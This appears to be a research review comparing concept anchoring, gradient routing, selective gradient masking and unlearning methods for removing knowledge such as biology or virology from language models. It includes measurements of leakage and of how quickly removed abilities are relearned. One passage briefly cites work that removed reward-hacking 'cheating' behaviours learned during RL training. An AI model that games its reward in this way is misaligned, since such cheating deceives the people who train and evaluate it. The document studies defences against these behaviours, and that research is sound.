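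*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* lists as an open question whether a transformer could bypass such an intervention, either through the residual stream or through attention to the tokens where the concept appears. This can't happen in an autoencoder where everything passes through one narrow layer. In a transformer, an early layer could copy red from the first operand to the equals sign, and subtracting red from the first operand after that would leave the copy in place.

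The state at the first operand may not have to represent red by the final layer, where it is used only to predict the next token, which is always a plus sign. So a pull that favours this state in every layer may, in the layers near the top, be shaping something that the model doesn't use for mixing colours.

Subtracting the anchored component at every position, from the embedding onwards, would stop attention from carrying it between positions, but would not remove any second copy of red on the other 63 axes. The probes that recovered the colour cube read all 64 numbers, so they can't show whether such a copy exists. Fitting a new probe after deleting axis 1 would be a simple check, and it is worth doing because Fraser earlier found that one model kept separate representations for colour names and hexadecimal codes.

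In the next stage, Fraser plans to add more ways of mixing colours to the language and to anchor an operation as well as a colour. He will vary the layers and test whether the damage from suppression is still proportional to the squared cosine. He also plans to compare anchoring with gradient routing, which controls which weights a labelled example may update, and with steering through sparse autoencoders.

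After that he wants to add equations marked true or false, and stop the model from completing certain equations while leaving it able to judge whether a completed one is right. This would be a small-scale analogue of a model that recognises a harmful behaviour but can't produce it. Suppressing red everywhere would probably impair both abilities, because the model needs red for both. To separate them, the model would have to use a different representation for producing the answer, and the anchor would have to capture that one.

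The project would move to natural language only after that. Fraser would train a small language model from scratch and start with sentiment, formality and refusal before trying a target that matters for safety. A last stage would adapt the method to an existing open model. Sycophancy is the leading candidate target across these later stages. If anchoring worked on a finished model, anchoring concepts early in training would matter less than Fraser and Wielopolski supposed.

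Jesse Hoogland, who heads the research organisation Timaeus and once employed Fraser, recommended an earlier version of the project to a funder but worried that this sequence might reach small language models too late and large ones too soon. He suggested spending more time on the small ones, even if that meant dropping the last stage. Fraser replied that he wants to stay with colours for now because a failure there would be interpretable, whereas a failure in a language model could have many causes unrelated to anchoring. That is a sound reason for testing suppression in the colour model first. But passage labels are most likely to fail with long passages, unrelated false positives and concepts that have no token of their own, and the colour language can easily reproduce only the last two of these.

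## Routing weight updates by document label

Anchoring requires knowing which token states to pull, and a label on a long passage does little to identify them. Gradient routing instead uses the label to decide which weights a document can change, so nobody has to find the tokens that carry the concept. What the network learns from the labelled documents collects in a reserved part of its weights, which a developer can delete later.

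### Controlling what an example can change

In an ordinary training step, the network processes some text and the loss measures its errors. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers and computes a gradient for every weight, which determines how the optimiser changes it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, altered only the backward half of this process. For each example, the designer chooses a mask m for some of the activations, the numbers that pass between layers. The code then replaces an activation x with

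x′ = m x + (1 − m) stop(x)

where stop(x) has the same value as x but passes no gradient back. Whatever m is, x′ equals x, so the network's output stays the same. But the gradient that flows back through x is now m times its usual size. With m = 1 the example trains the earlier weights normally, and with m = 0 it can't reach them by that path.

Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits, routing digits 0–4 to one half of its 32-number code and 5–9 to the other half. They then trained a separate decoder on the second half alone. It could rebuild 5–9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This is a good check for hidden copies of information about the low digits, because a new decoder would have found any usable trace of them.

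In the experiment closest to anchoring, the team trained a 20-layer language model with 303 million parameters on web text. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradient in layers 6 to 18 through every dimension of the residual stream except the first. Within those layers, learning to predict "California" could change only the weights that write to that first dimension.

After training, they compared this axis with the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens. "California" was the closest match, and the top ten also included Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento, although the mask had never applied to those words. Adding a single number to this dimension steered the model towards text about California. Routing can therefore put a concept on a chosen axis without an anchor loss. But the labels were exact, since the program only had to recognise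 a word, and the concept came out broader than intended, including Texas as well as Sacramento, which arguably belongs to it.

### Deletion with some labels missing

To test removal, Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories. They labeled a story unwanted if it mentioned a forest, a tree or a woodland, which 20% of the stories did. They added extra neurons to some layers, routed the weight updates from selected tokens in the unwanted stories to those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. A few steps of fine-tuning on the other stories then repaired some of the damage from the deletion.

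When every unwanted story had a label, filtering those stories out of training was the most robust method. When labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 unwanted stories. Routing also worsened performance on the other stories, and the decline grew with the amount of text routed.

In a larger test, the team routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting the neurons was not selective, since it raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general web text. The effect became selective only after the team fine-tuned the model on web text and then retrained it on two virology examples. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on web text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens lowered the virology increase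 only to 0.17, so the deletion had affected other words too.

### Absorption

In these experiments, routing some examples also affected related unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They suggest that labelled examples create features in the reserved part of the network that also help to predict unlabelled examples of the same kind, leaving only a small error for the other weights to learn from.

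As a toy example, suppose a network's output on a Spanish sentence is r + k, where r comes from the reserved weights and k from all the others, and the correct output is 1. The squared error has the same gradient for r and k, so training on unlabelled Spanish changes both by the same amount until they add up to 1. If both start at 0, each ends at 0.5, and deleting the reserved weights removes only half the ability. If labelled examples have already raised r to 0.9, both rise by 0.05, and only 0.05 remains after deletion. A network trained on filtered data has no reserved weights, so any Spanish the filter misses raises k all the way to 1.

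The part of the network reserved for the concept must therefore be active while the network reads unlabelled text. In DEMix, a design that Cloud and colleagues used for comparison, labelled and unlabelled documents pass through separate modules. The module for labelled stories did not help predict the unlabelled ones, so the rest of the network had to learn them in full. Deleting the module therefore did not remove the network's ability to predict unwanted stories unless every one of them had a label.

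### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 neurons in the feed-forward network. Training handles three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as unwanted passes through the whole network, but the program sets the gradients of all unreserved weights to zero before the optimiser acts. Only the reserved weights change.
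- Text confidently labelled as harmless passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero. Only the other weights change, and they learn to work without the reserved part.
- All other text trains the whole network in the usual way.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The training on harmless text prepares the network for this deletion. Cloud and colleagues kept all the neurons active throughout training, which may be why deletion damaged their models so much.

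The new method also applies the mask in a different place. A feed-forward network first computes its hidden activations a, then multiplies them by an output matrix W. If g is the gradient at its output, backpropagation computes

gradient of W = g aᵀ

gradient of a = Wᵀ g

Cloud and colleagues masked the gradient of a. This protects the weights that compute a, but the gradient of W doesn't depend on the gradient of a, so labelled text still changes the unreserved part of W. The mask also stops the signal from reaching earlier layers, which distorts the training of every weight there. Shilov and colleagues instead let backpropagation run normally, then discard the gradients of all unreserved weights, including those in W.

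When Shilov and colleagues let labelled text update the output matrices but otherwise kept their own method, the trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge became worse than with simple filtering. At the end of training, the original method's losses were about the same as those of a filtered model after 20% of training.

### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues first tested their method by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They knew the language of every story, so they could leave any share of the Spanish stories unlabelled and measure leakage, the share of learning from those unlabelled stories that ended up outside the reserved weights.

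To get a scale for this, they trained ordinary models on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish. They could then look up how much Spanish an ordinary model needs to reach a given loss. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens:

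leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

A filter that missed the same 144 million tokens would have a leakage of 1, because the model would learn from them normally.

Leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more, even though their reserved part made up a larger share of the network (12.5% of the feed-forward neurons in the 8-million-parameter model, against about 3% in the largest). This is encouraging for larger models in general, but the larger models tested also trained on more text, so size may not be the only cause.

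Spanish is an easy case because its vocabulary is largely different from that of English. Measuring leakage in tokens can also understate how much Spanish the model retains. A model learns most from its first examples of a language, so a leakage of 0.7% of the tokens can leave behind more than 0.7% of the ability. The method also made the model worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model ended with about the same English loss that a filtered model had reached after 80% of its training.

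### Gradients and false positives

Absorption implies that unlabelled Spanish mostly changes the reserved weights. To check this, Shilov and colleagues took a model trained with complete labels and computed gradients on new stories without masking. They divided the size of each gradient by the size of the corresponding weights. By this measure, Spanish stories produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than in the other weights. They also produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than English stories did.

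The evidence about the other weights is less clear. Their gradients were only slightly larger for English than for the other language. The team did not find substantial leakage, although gradients of such similar size would seem to predict it. Shilov and colleagues suggest that a gradient's direction matters as well as its size. The test also used a model that had already specialised with complete labels, so it can't show how absorption begins when labels are scarce.

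In an appendix, the team also added false positives by labelling a random share of the English stories as Spanish. Masking removed more Spanish than filtering unless the labels covered every Spanish story, and its advantage was greatest when they covered 40% to 80%. Masking usually preserved English less well than filtering, but this gap narrowed as the labels got worse. The narrowing makes sense because false positives harm both methods. Filtering discards the mislabelled English, and masking uses it to train only weights that are later removed.

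These errors were random, and the English sample used to train the network without its reserved part always had correct labels. A virology filter that wrongly marks every article on malware would be a harder test. Those articles would train only the reserved weights, so deleting those weights would probably remove knowledge of malware too.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In the second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, using a real classifier to give each article one label. The unwanted material was biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. Many other articles, such as those about diseases, also contain some biology. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

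The table gives results after deletion. The percentages show how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, so ideally they are high for biology and low for everything else. The last column gives the number of fine-tuning steps needed to bring performance on biology back to the level of an ordinary model.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring topics | General knowledge | Steps to recover |
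|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Selective masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on general knowledge because they were trained with the same compute on a corpus with less science. Masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5%.

The masked model was trained on all the medical articles that the weak filter kept, yet it had less knowledge of biology than the weakly filtered model. This suggests that the biology in those articles went mostly into the reserved weights, even though the articles had no biology label. But deleting those weights also removed much more knowledge of neighbouring topics than weak filtering did. Masking still gave a better trade-off than either filter, because its loss on biology was higher at any given loss on neighbouring topics.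 The team found a similar pattern when they removed military topics.

For the recovery test, they fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text. They also tested RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which pushes a finished model's internal states for unwanted text towards a random direction. The RMU model regained its knowledge of biology after 50 steps, or 13 million biology tokens. The masked model needed 92 million tokens, about two thirds of all the biology text in the corpus, so it had to relearn much of the subject.

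However, masking was no more robust than filtering. It led the weak filter by only 25 steps, and that lead disappeared when the team compared models with equal general knowledge. The masked model's biology loss also fell faster at first, which suggests that masking removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

A single training run could in principle produce a full model for trusted users and a restricted one for everyone else. With the settings used here, the full model was poor at biology even before deletion, and an ordinary model could match it there with 85% less compute. With looser masking, an ordinary model could match the full model's biology performance with 30% less compute before deletion and 88% less after it.

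These models are tiny by current standards. Text about a dangerous subject would probably be much rarer than biology is in Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues measured loss rather than whether a model could carry out a dangerous task. They expect a user could restore some of the ability by putting the missing information in the prompt.

### Larger models and finished models

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended routing to several topics at once by giving a model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run produces many versions of the model. With complete labels, the version that kept only the virology module closely matched a model trained on filtered data, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

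The team then removed half the labels. After deletion, the routed model did as well on the unwanted topics as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model matched one 85% of the way through. Routing was clearly better, but the model kept considerable ability on those topics. Some of that ability would remain even with perfect filtering, because general text also helps a model predict specialised text. Roland and colleagues attribute routing's advantage to absorption but acknowledge that they haven't tested this directly.

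All these methods require training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead started from already trained mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small feed-forward networks and use only a few of them for each token. They added eight new experts to every layer, allowed text about hazardous biology to train only those experts, and then deleted them. One model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology fell from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing would score 25%.

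But on another model, deleting the experts only lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, so the team used a light version of RMU to bring it down to 29.6%. Much of the knowledge evidently remained in the original experts and the attention weights, which is the main difficulty with starting from a finished model.

Jin and colleagues also report that the first model's score rose only to 42.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, while a model treated with RMU alone went from 44.1% to 78.3%. However, they fine-tuned their own model with the new experts in place and deleted those experts afterwards. The result therefore shows that a developer can continue training before release without undoing most of the removal, but not that the released model would resist fine-tuning by someone else.

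### What token labels add

The filters in these comparisons removed whole documents. Rathi and Radford also removed individual tokens, to keep a model from learning medicine while still letting it learn biology. In the stronger version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder during training and ignored the model's predictions of medical tokens.

For the same loss on medical text, models trained with token filtering were better at biology than models trained with document filtering, and the difference grew with scale. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the compute to match the document-filtered model on medical text, and less than 1/7,000 to match the token-filtered one. The document classifier was more accurate at its own task (F1 of 0.94, against 0.89 for the token classifier), so token filtering's advantage came from finer labels rather than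 more accurate ones.

Token filtering also made the removal harder to reverse. At the same model size, restoring medical ability took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering with placeholders as after RMU, compared with 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

Filtering has no absorption to compensate for missed tokens. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in random labelling errors made filtering much less effective. They could make up for a poor classifier by removing more text, but the model then learned everything else more slowly.

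Coarse labels can produce useful token labels. Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its document or sentence and trained a token classifier on these labels. It was only slightly worse than a classifier trained on token labels. Models trained on text it had filtered were also only slightly worse, though the gap grew with scale. Medicine suits this approach because most ordinary words in a medical article also occur in other articles, as Doran and Ray's condition requires. A developer could use the same kind of classifier to choose tokens for routing or anchoring. But half the tokens in Rathi and Radford's training data were medical, so the result may not hold for a rare concept.

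### How routing compares with anchoring

Anchoring needs far fewer labels than Selective Gradient Masking. In Fraser's transformer, only 8% of the lines that began with pure red had a label, and no line had to be labeled as lacking red. Selective Gradient Masking's best leakage figures come from experiments in which at least 60% of the unwanted text had a label, and it also needs a sample of text known to be harmless.

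Routing is less sensitive than an anchor term to where in a document the concept occurs. An anchor term that pulls every token in a labelled passage also changes how the model represents tokens unrelated to the concept. Routing doesn't prescribe a representation for any token. The word "the" in a biology article trains only the reserved weights, but the other weights can learn it from millions of other articles. When Roland and colleagues deleted a module, loss increased mainly on a small set of tokens specific to its topic, so the document labels had separated topic words from ordinary words without a pooling rule. Shilov and colleagues found a broader increase across biology tokens, so the selectivity may vary with the topic or the method.

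This separation depends on how much the concept helps the model predict text. Knowledge of biology makes the words of a biology article much easier to predict. Knowing that Dana is lying about the car may barely help a model predict the next word, so routing passages that contain lies might mostly teach the reserved weights about used cars. But routing can work for some kinds of behaviour. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it while training models by reward. They labelled whole responses, and although the labels did not cover some kinds of cheating, deleting the reserved part removed those kinds too.

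Routing identifies the weights that learned from certain documents, while anchoring identifies a direction, which gives every token a score and allows graded suppression. A routed module can still be adjusted gradually, as Roland and colleagues showed when they restored an ability by increasing the module's output from zero to its normal strength. Cloud and colleagues suggest that strong activity in a reserved module could also serve as a warning that the model is using the ability.

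Routing can change the model's representations as well as its weights. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, repeated the Wikipedia experiment but kept the reserved weights and varied how much of the training used masking. More masking moved the average states of biology articles further from those of other articles. Two conventional unlearning methods then did about four times less damage to other knowledge, and a third did 1.3 times less. Separation changed most when masking covered the last 60% of training instead of the last 40%, so starting late may be less effective. Wybitul and colleagues did not look for a single direction that represents biology.

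The evidence for removing a topic from a language model is much stronger for routing than for anchoring. Several teams have deleted the reserved weights and measured what the model lost, both in models of up to 5 billion parameters trained from scratch and in an already trained model with 35 billion. Anchoring has been tried in a transformer only with one colour in a very small model, without a test of removal. Routing has come closest to placing a concept on a known axis in the California experiment, which used exact word labels. If Cloud and colleagues had instead routed every token of each passage that mentions California in the same way, the other content in those passages would have had to share that single dimension too.

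## How weak labels make removal incomplete or too broad

A passage is positive if it contains even one carrier of the concept, but removing the concept means reaching all its carriers. If a passage contains three signs of a lie, a detector that finds only the first still labels the passage correctly, but deleting only that one leaves the model with two working representations of the lie.

### Three carriers and one label

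Suppose a ten-token passage has three carriers and seven bystanders. All ten states start at right angles to the anchor, so each is at distance 1 from it. The table shows how much the anchor loss falls as training moves tokens onto the anchor.

| Tokens at the anchor | Soft minimum, β = 10 | Soft minimum, β = 1 | Even average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One carrier | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
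| All three carriers | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| All ten tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the sharp rule, one carrier accounts for 77% of the possible reduction. Once it reaches the anchor, each of the other two gets about 0.005% of the pull, so training barely moves them. Suppression would then clear the first carrier but leave the other two unchanged, and later tokens could still get the concept from them through attention.

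The even average makes the opposite error. The three carriers account for only 30% of the loss, and training can lower the rest only by moving the seven bystanders. Suppression would then subtract something from seven words unrelated to the concept. The soft rule at β = 1 falls in between. After one carrier arrives, the two remaining carriers and the seven bystanders each get 8.5% of the pull, because all nine are equally far away. Repulsion holds back the bystanders, but also the two remaining carriers.

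Whether carriers get left behind depends on how different they are. Three occurrences of the same word start from the same initial vector and will probably move together, but a crude lie and a subtle one may not. If the subtle kind also occurs in other labelled passages without a stronger carrier, the pull can reach it there. Finding carriers requires every bystander to appear sometimes in a negative passage, as Doran and Ray showed. Removal seems to also require every kind of carrier to appear sometimes without a stronger one. Fraser's colour lines met this requirement easily, because an orange often occurred in a line without red. Natural text may not meet it, especially if only a small fraction of tokens expresses a concept strongly.

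Fraser has observed the even pull moving bystanders in a transformer. Stray carriers are so far only a prediction from the formula, and nobody has reported observing them.

### Copies left outside the anchor

Even a well-anchored carrier can hold a second copy of the concept in directions other than the anchor. A state of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 to the anchor has a remainder of length 0.44 in those directions, since 0.9² + 0.44² ≈ 1. At a cosine of 0.99, the remainder is still 0.14. The anchor term doesn't constrain what the remainder represents, and a later layer can amplify even a small component if that component is useful.

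Nobody has yet removed anything from an anchored language model, so this failure is an inference there. In ordinary models, there is good evidence that erasing a concept in one place leaves it in another. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) noted that the leading erasure methods edit only the feed-forward layers, and suspected that the embeddings, the initial vectors of the tokens, also hold some of the knowledge. Their method, EMBER, breaks the embeddings into directions that small groups of tokens share. For Harry Potter, such a group might include "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand". EMBER then subtracts the concept's directions from the embeddings.

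The tests covered 18 concepts on two models, using multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. RMU, the method that pushes internal states towards a random direction, lowered the larger model's accuracy to 22.8%, which looks like complete removal. Retraining the erased models on a few paragraphs about each concept raised accuracy to between 70% and 76% with earlier methods, but only to 35% with EMBER combined with an edit to the feed-forward layers.

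A method that finds the carrier token but the wrong direction will remove little of the concept. When Suslik and colleagues added noise to the same embeddings in the larger model, it still answered 76.9% of the questions correctly. Replacing the embeddings with an average left accuracy at 69.6%, while subtracting only the concept's directions brought it down to 45.8%.

Fraser's anchor already acts on the embeddings, which should help. The obvious remedy for any remaining copy of the concept is to remove the anchored component, fit a new probe to what is left, and reserve a second dimension if the probe still detects the concept. Each extra dimension makes the removal more complete but also adds an axis that harmless concepts may overlap with.

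### A topic in place of the concept

If all the labelled lies come from police interviews, training pulls the word "detective" toward the anchored direction as consistently as it pulls the lies. Deleting that direction could then damage the network's handling of truthful interviews while leaving its handling of lies in letters unchanged, so the removal would be both too broad and incomplete.

No experiment has shown this for anchoring. The closest parallel is *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on removing knowledge from finished models. It describes training a model to stop completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The model can do this by losing the fact, the meaning of "capital", or even the habit of putting a noun after "is". The model also unlearned that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly as it unlearned the fact about Paris. The effect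 barely carried over to languages with other alphabets, which suggests that training had mostly damaged the model's understanding of the English word.

The target there was a single exact sentence, so coarse labels didn't cause the excess. A passage label would leave even more ways to satisfy the training signal. Researchers have seen overly broad removal with document labels, but that was in gradient routing, where deleting biology also removed a good deal of medicine and chemistry.

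The same progress report recommends filtering weight updates so that training changes a weight only if the change both serves the removal and improves performance on examples the model should keep. This worked better than repairing the damage afterwards. A developer could try a similar filter on the anchor term's updates, but it would help only if the examples to keep included truthful police interviews. Without them, the filter would have no information about which part of an interview is harmless.

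### Information that has moved on, or that later layers rebuild

Suppose the state at "red" has a component of 0.9 on the anchored axis 1 and 0.3 on axis 7. Suppression sets the component on axis 1 to zero. If a later layer reads axis 7 and writes three times its value to axis 1, that component returns to 0.9. Suppressing axis 1 again after that layer would remove it, but the layer could instead write to axis 8, which isn't suppressed.

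There is some evidence of this in finished models. The study of derailing responses had to subtract its direction at all 80 layers because later layers could restore it. Fraser and Wielopolski also cite research on networks that route around an ablation, an effect known as "compensatory masquerade". The concept may also have reached another token through attention before the subtraction. With line labels, Fraser found that every position in a line aligned with the anchor when the first operand was red. He hasn't yet tested whether a model can use such a record after suppression.

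The even pull may remove the concept more completely than a sharper pull that settles on the operand, even though it is worse at finding the carrier. It draws the record at the equals sign onto the same axis as the original, so subtracting that axis at every position would remove both. The sharper pull leaves the record in whatever direction training gave it. However, removal after the even pull could also do more damage to bystanders. Fraser could check this by suppressing red in his first anchored transformer and in the later ones, where the token was selected during training, then comparing the results.

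### Surface forms that the labels never covered

Labels cover only the wordings that the annotator or classifier recognises. In experiment 2.1.5, which Fraser describes on Manifund, his toy model kept separate representations for colour names and hexadecimal codes. His probes at every depth showed that the model represented a named colour as a single unit, but represented and calculated with a hex colour one channel at a time.

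The representations stayed separate even in the version that could mix a name with a code. So a model's ability to combine two forms of a concept doesn't show that it stores them in one place.

Fraser has not tested how this affects removal, but the consequence is fairly clear. If only lines with colour names had labels, the anchor would hold the named red, and deleting it would probably leave #f00 working. Labelling the hex lines too might not be enough, because the codes for red (#f00), yellow (#ff0), magenta (#f0f) and white (#fff) all begin with the same digit. A model that reads from left to right can't tell them apart from that digit alone. If the pull settled on the first "f", deletion would damage yellow, magenta and white as well.

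The problem extends beyond colours. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) gave models the same kind of English text in up to eight artificial vocabularies. "Apple" had a different token in each, with nothing to connect them. A 42-million-parameter model with eight vocabularies needed five times as many training steps as a model with one to reach the same loss. Sharing what it learned across vocabularies would have avoided most of this slowdown. Models with up to about a billion parameters showed the same kind of slowdown.

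Howe and Wingate then added pairs to the training data, each presenting one text in two of the vocabularies. The models quickly learned to translate almost perfectly, but with two vocabularies the pairs didn't reduce the penalty for mixing them. With eight, the billion-parameter model began to benefit only when pairs made up half of its training data. When the researchers gave all the versions of a word the same initial vector, the penalty disappeared, so a shared solution existed that ordinary training had not found.

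Color names and hex codes are a worst case, because they have no tokens in common. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) compared bilingual models with different amounts of shared vocabulary. The models' embeddings captured relations of meaning between the languages when there was any overlap, but much more weakly when there was none. Two English descriptions of the same lie share most of their words, so their embeddings are probably closer together than those of "red" and #f00. But removal can still miss some descriptions of a concept. In image generation, *EMMA* (2025) tested five erasure methods and found that none fully removed a concept, which often reappeared when a prompt described it without naming it.

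A developer can label examples of every known form of a concept, and anchoring needs few labels for each, but no list of forms will be complete. A useful test is to leave one known form unlabelled and check whether it still ends up at the anchor. If it doesn't, there is little reason to expect that forms nobody thought of will end up there.

### Traces that make relearning easier

Weight ablation can remove a concept from a network's output but leave most of the parts that recognised it. In the five-dimensional colour network of Fraser and Wielopolski, the encoder writes to axis 1 through ten weights and a bias, and the decoder reads from it through ten more weights. Deleting red sets these 21 numbers to zero. The encoder's two hidden layers are unchanged, so they keep whatever they had learned about telling red from other colours. Further training would only have to reconnect these layers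 to restore red.

The published experiments include no relearning test, so it is unknown whether this makes red unusually easy to relearn. Document labels have produced a similar effect in routing, where Shilov and colleagues' masked model at first recovered biology faster than a filtered one. Sharp pooling could add to the problem by leaving a stray carrier that still represents the concept, because the model then only has to learn to use it again.

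One remedy is to delete more than the axis, including the weights in earlier layers that mainly contribute to it. Gradient routing identifies such weights, so it might work well with anchoring. The anchor would fix the direction, and a reserved set of weights would hold what produces it. Nobody seems to have tried this.

### Can the geometry bound side effects in advance?

In his Manifund proposal, Fraser claims that anchoring lets a developer bound the side effects of removing a concept before running the intervention, because the developer knows where the concept is and the bound follows from the geometry. He describes anchoring as the only method of placing concepts during training that has this property.

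The geometry does give an exact answer to a narrower question. Suppression moves a state by |cos θ|, where θ is its angle to the anchor. If F is everything the network does afterwards, and K is the largest factor by which F can stretch a displacement, then

|F(z′) − F(z)| ≤ K |cos θ|

Anchoring makes the cosines easy to measure and keeps most of them small, but it doesn't limit K, which depends on the trained weights. If each of the four layers in Fraser's transformer can at most double a displacement, K is 2^4 = 16. A state at a random angle to the anchor typically has a cosine of about 0.125, so suppressing it once, before the first layer, could change the final state by up to 16 × 0.125 = 2. Two states of length 1 can never be further apart than 2, so the bound doesn't rule out any change. Real layers will usually stretch a displacement much less, but a bound has to cover the worst case.

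Attention makes the problem harder. In the autoencoders, a state at right angles to the anchor didn't move, so the decoder's output for it couldn't change. In a transformer, a bystander may stay where it is and still receive different information through attention from a carrier that moved. The bystander's angle to the anchor doesn't limit that change.

Even for the autoencoder, the measured errors for red were slightly above both predictions, so the predictions are estimates, although Fraser and Wielopolski call them theoretical bounds. The error can be at most 1, which would mean the network rebuilt red as cyan. The squared relation between cosine and error was much more successful, but it predicts only relative damage, so someone still has to measure the damage to at least one colour to set the scale.

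Suppression also makes aligned states shorter than 1, while the later layers were trained only on states of length 1. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, argue that natural states fill only a small, curved region of the available space, and that edits which leave this region do more harm to other concepts. Their method edits a state only along the directions in which nearby natural states vary, and limits each step to a fraction of the distance to those neighbours. In tests across 119 text and image settings, constraining earlier methods in this way removed the target more thoroughly, with little harm to other concepts. Two displacements of the same length can therefore do different amounts of damage, which a formula based on length alone can't capture.

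Supporters of anchoring can reasonably reply that a developer who has fixed the direction can run ordinary text through the model, list the tokens with large cosines, and see which harmless concepts are at risk before deleting anything. Fraser contrasts this with gradient routing, whose side effects researchers learn only by experiment. He also reports that choosing where a deleted concept should go removed the variation between training runs. A well-chosen target would also keep states in a region that later layers can handle. Wybitul and colleagues provide some independent support, since all three of their unlearning methods did less damage in models that better separated the unwanted topic from the rest.

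These points support the more modest claim that anchoring can probably help predict which states are most exposed and, after one measurement, roughly how the damage will compare between them. That would be useful, but the prediction still needs testing in each model. It also covers only side effects, and the formula gives no information about a copy of the concept that lies off the anchor.

### Does knowing the location make removal work?

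The case for anchoring assumes that something is easier to remove when its location is known. An influential early result seemed to contradict this. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. To locate a fact, they added noise to its subject so that the model lost the answer, then restored the internal states a few layers at a time. If restoring certain layers brought the answer back, those layers presumably carried the fact. They then edited single layers to make the model give a false answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden.

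Hase and colleagues found that a fact's measured location in a model barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. At the layer that editing methods normally use, the correlation between edit success and how strongly the fact was located there was slightly negative (−0.13). Which layer they edited explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the fact's measured location raised this only to 94.8%. When they tried other kinds of edit, including erasing facts, location added at most 3.2 percentage points.

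They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. If intervening at a location changes the output, that doesn't show that the knowledge was stored there. But they also measured success by the output, so an edit that overrides a fact can get the same score as one that removes it.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, used tests that can separate the two. They edited facts about which sport an athlete plays, in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. One set of edits targeted components with a large effect on the answer. The other covered the same number of weights but targeted the layers where the model first looks up the sport, which the team found by checking where a probe's accuracy rose fastest.

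The team then retrained each edited model on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited at the output-related components recovered as much as 63% of the lost facts, compared with about 20% for those edited at the lookup layers. Probes also showed that after some of the output-related edits, early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly, even though the model had learned to answer differently.

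This relearning result comes from only one of the team's tasks. On a second set of facts, relearning was so hard after every kind of edit that the test couldn't distinguish between them. Still, the result explains much of the apparent conflict with Hase and colleagues, because edits in many places can change an answer, but removing the knowledge depends on editing its source.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of choosing the location in advance. They point out that agreement between two methods for finding knowledge doesn't show that either is right, so they decided beforehand where the knowledge would go. They took 1,200 profiles from an existing data set of fictional people, with phone numbers, email addresses and similar details, and divided them into six groups. In models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, each group's data could update only its own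 randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights.

Current unlearning methods made these models stop giving the details, but mostly by changing the wrong weights, and the details could resurface. Restricting a simple method to the right weights erased the details thoroughly and made them much harder to bring back.

This is encouraging for the idea behind anchoring, but here every training sample had a correct label, and the gradient mask guaranteed that this data changed only the chosen weights. An anchor term with passage labels provides neither of these guarantees. It encourages some states to point in a chosen direction, but the network can use any weights to produce them. The evidence therefore suggests that knowing the true location helps, but leaves open whether passage labels can establish one.

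### What a removal test should contain

A good test of removal needs new probes, trained after the removal. A probe trained beforehand measures the old direction, so it will fail once that direction is gone, even if a copy of the concept remains elsewhere. Avitan and colleagues retrain their probe from scratch every eight rounds of editing because a new probe can detect information that the previous one missed. The new probes should cover every layer and position.

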